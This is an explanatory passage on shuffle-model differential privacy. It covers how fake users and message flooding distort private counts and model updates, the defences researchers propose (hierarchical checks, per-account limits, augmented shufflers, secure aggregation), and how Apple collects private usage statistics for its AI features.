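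Randomisation can give fake users extra weight. The developer scales up the messages to correct for coin flips, but a fake user can skip the coin flip. In the local model, a fake yes therefore counts as 1.58 votes at ε = 1 and 10.5 votes at ε = 0.1. *Differentially Private Histograms in the Shuffle Model from Fake Users* (2021) credits Cheu, Smith and Ullman with proving that powerful attacks of this kind are inevitable in the local model, and that they become stronger with stricter privacy or larger data. With 100,000 users, the one-bit shuffled protocol largely avoids the problem. A fake yes counts as only 1.002 votes because so few of the messages are coin flips.

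The bit list used for long menus is more vulnerable to fake users. With 1,000 possible complaints and a 5.5% chance of flipping each bit, an honest device sends a list with about 56 ones. A fake user can choose which 56 complaints to mark, and the list will look normal. A hundred fake users marking the same 56 would add about 106 false supporters to each, more than the typical privacy error of 81.

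#### Flooding the pile

An attacker who can send any number of messages does much more damage. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* simulated a vote among 16.8 million users, half of whom voted yes. One attacker sent as many yes messages as there were users, and the estimated count of yes votes was wrong by 200%, whether the protocol used one message per user or several.

The paper's defence arranges users in a tree of groups. The top group contains everyone, and it splits into halves, then quarters, and so on down to groups of perhaps a few hundred. Each group has its own shuffler and produces its own private total.

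1. The developer checks whether each of the smallest groups has a plausible total, and drops any group that doesn't.
2. Moving up the tree, the developer compares each group's total with the sum of its two halves.
3. If they differ by more than the privacy noise can explain, the developer discards the larger group's total and uses the sum instead.

This reduced the error in the simulated vote to about 0.003%. But every user took part at many levels, and the number of messages per user with split-and-mix rose from 6 to 140.

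The defence limits the damage without removing it, because an attacker can send slightly fewer messages than would be noticed. In a test with 65,536 users, one attacker raised the average error from 1.5 votes to 78. That is still below the sampling error of 128 for a vote of this size, but the error grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so ten could push it to several hundred.

#### Limiting messages per account

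If the shuffler accepts only one message per account, ten attackers can shift the count in a single-message vote by only about ten. Researchers disagree about whether a shuffler can enforce this limit. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks* considers authentication unrealistic, since shufflers often run over networks designed to hide their users. Asi and colleagues expect typical shufflers to be able to enforce it, because the first server in a mix network sees who sends each encrypted message and can count each sender's messages. A chat company whose users log in should be able to arrange this or issue tokens.

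A limit on messages per user works best when no single message can do much harm. In the earlier example with 100,000 users, a split-and-mix share can be any number up to about 67 million, so one user can move the total almost anywhere while staying within the seven-message limit.

Model updates have a similar problem. In Asi and colleagues' protocol, a device sends a separate message for each number in the transformed update, and each message can change the sum by order 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. An honest user's messages cover all the positions, and the whole update has a length of at most 1. A malicious user can aim every message at the same position, so that they add up to a vector with a length of order √d, or roughly 30 for 1,000 parameters and 1,000 for a million.

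Asi and colleagues proved that this weakness isn't peculiar to their protocol. In any private protocol that adds up the messages from a single shuffler, k malicious users can cause a squared error of at least order

k · d / log²(nd).

Their protocol uses a separate shuffler for every position, and each shuffler accepts one message per user. This limits the squared error to order k, so a malicious user can do little more than submit a false update. Balle and colleagues use a similar arrangement for sums, sending each of a user's m messages to a different shuffler.

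Capping each position separately takes more memory than capping a user's total number of messages, because the server must store which positions each user has already filled instead of just one counter per user. Asi and colleagues calculate that for 100 million users and a million parameters, the counters take a few hundred megabytes and the separate records 12 terabytes. The difference hardly matters at a smaller scale. For 100,000 users and 1,000 parameters, the separate records would fit into about 12.5 megabytes.

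### Shufflers that add the noise themselves

Colluding users and fake users both take advantage of the fact that devices add the noise. In an augmented shuffle protocol, the shuffler does more than shuffle. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols* proposes a version for menus in which the devices add no noise at all:

1. Each device encrypts its user's true answer for the developer and sends it to the shuffler.
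2. The shuffler may discard some of the messages at random.
3. For each option on the menu, it adds a random number of dummy votes, encrypted in the same way.
4. It shuffles everything and sends it to the developer, who decrypts the votes and subtracts the average number of dummies.

Other users never know any of the noise, so they can't help the developer remove it, and ε stays the same however many of them collude. A fake user can only choose a false answer, which counts as one vote at any ε. In the paper's tests, the best version was also more accurate, with a squared error 100 to 10,000 times smaller than that of existing shuffled protocols. At ε = 1, its error in each count would be about 2.8 votes, the same as in the central model.

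*Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) extends the idea to very long lists of possible answers, but requires a second round of communication between the shuffler and the developer. Murakami and colleagues avoid the second round by compressing the answers, which reduces the data by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

Users therefore have to trust the shuffler more. If it colludes with the developer, the developer sees everyone's true answer, because there is no local privacy guarantee. Even if the shuffler reveals only how many dummies it added, the developer can work out the exact counts. Murakami and colleagues therefore run the shuffler inside secure hardware and hide the number of dummies by always reserving extra memory. Their analysis doesn't cover attacks that measure how long the program runs, but they say a constant running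 time would prevent these.

### Revealing only the sum

Secure aggregation computes the sum without the pile of messages. In the simplest form, each device splits its user's number into two random shares, as in split-and-mix, but sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum for all users. Neither server alone learns anything about Ana's number. The devices or the servers still have to add noise to make the sum differentially private.

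For a yes-or-no vote, the developer learns only a count with either shuffling or secure aggregation. Secure aggregation has a clearer advantage for model updates, because a device can send a whole update as two long messages, while an accurate shuffled protocol needs on the order of 1,000 messages for 1,000 parameters.

Systems like Prio also deal better with malicious users than a shuffler does. In Prio, which Asi and colleagues cite, each device proves that its hidden numbers are within the allowed range. If the servers enforce the limit on an update's length, a false update can move the sum by a distance of at most 2. Asi and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is harder to build than a shuffler, but conclude that a shuffler may not be enough when robustness matters.

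The servers must agree in advance on what to add up, while a developer with the shuffled messages can analyse them in ways nobody planned. Long menus are also awkward, because a two-server protocol that Murakami and colleagues cite for them takes four rounds of communication between the servers. If the two servers collude, they can reconstruct Ana's number exactly unless her device added noise.

### What Apple collects

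Apple uses differential privacy to learn how people use its AI features and, in one case, to produce training data. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes two systems, both limited to users who have agreed to share device analytics.

The first finds popular requests for Genmoji, emoji that an AI model draws from a description. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a certain fragment of text. A device may answer truthfully or send a random reply, which names another fragment or reports no match. Apple adds enough randomness that it can see a term only once hundreds of people have used it. It uses the results to test its models on typical requests, including ones that combine several things, such as a dinosaur in a cowboy hat.

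The second system helps Apple improve features such as email summaries without collecting any emails. A language model writes many artificial messages on a range of topics, and Apple sends numerical representations of these messages to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of its user's recent emails and reports which artificial message is closest. Apple learns which messages the devices choose most often and uses those to create training or test data. Statistically, this is the same task as counting how many users pick each complaint from a list.

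Apple doesn't say which model of differential privacy it uses. The devices randomise their own replies, as in both the local and the shuffled model, and Apple says the replies arrive without an IP address or any identifier that could be linked to an Apple account. That resembles the shuffled model, but Apple mentions no shuffler and doesn't say whether its guarantee relies on mixing the replies. It also gives no value for ε. The threshold of "hundreds" doesn't show which model Apple uses, because Apple doesn't say how many devices it asks. At ε = 1, the local model's error is about 300 with 100,000 devices and 3,000 with 10 million.

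Users of these systems still have to trust Apple a good deal, because it both writes the software that randomises the replies and receives them. Apple doesn't mention an independent party that removes the network addresses in its description of the systems.
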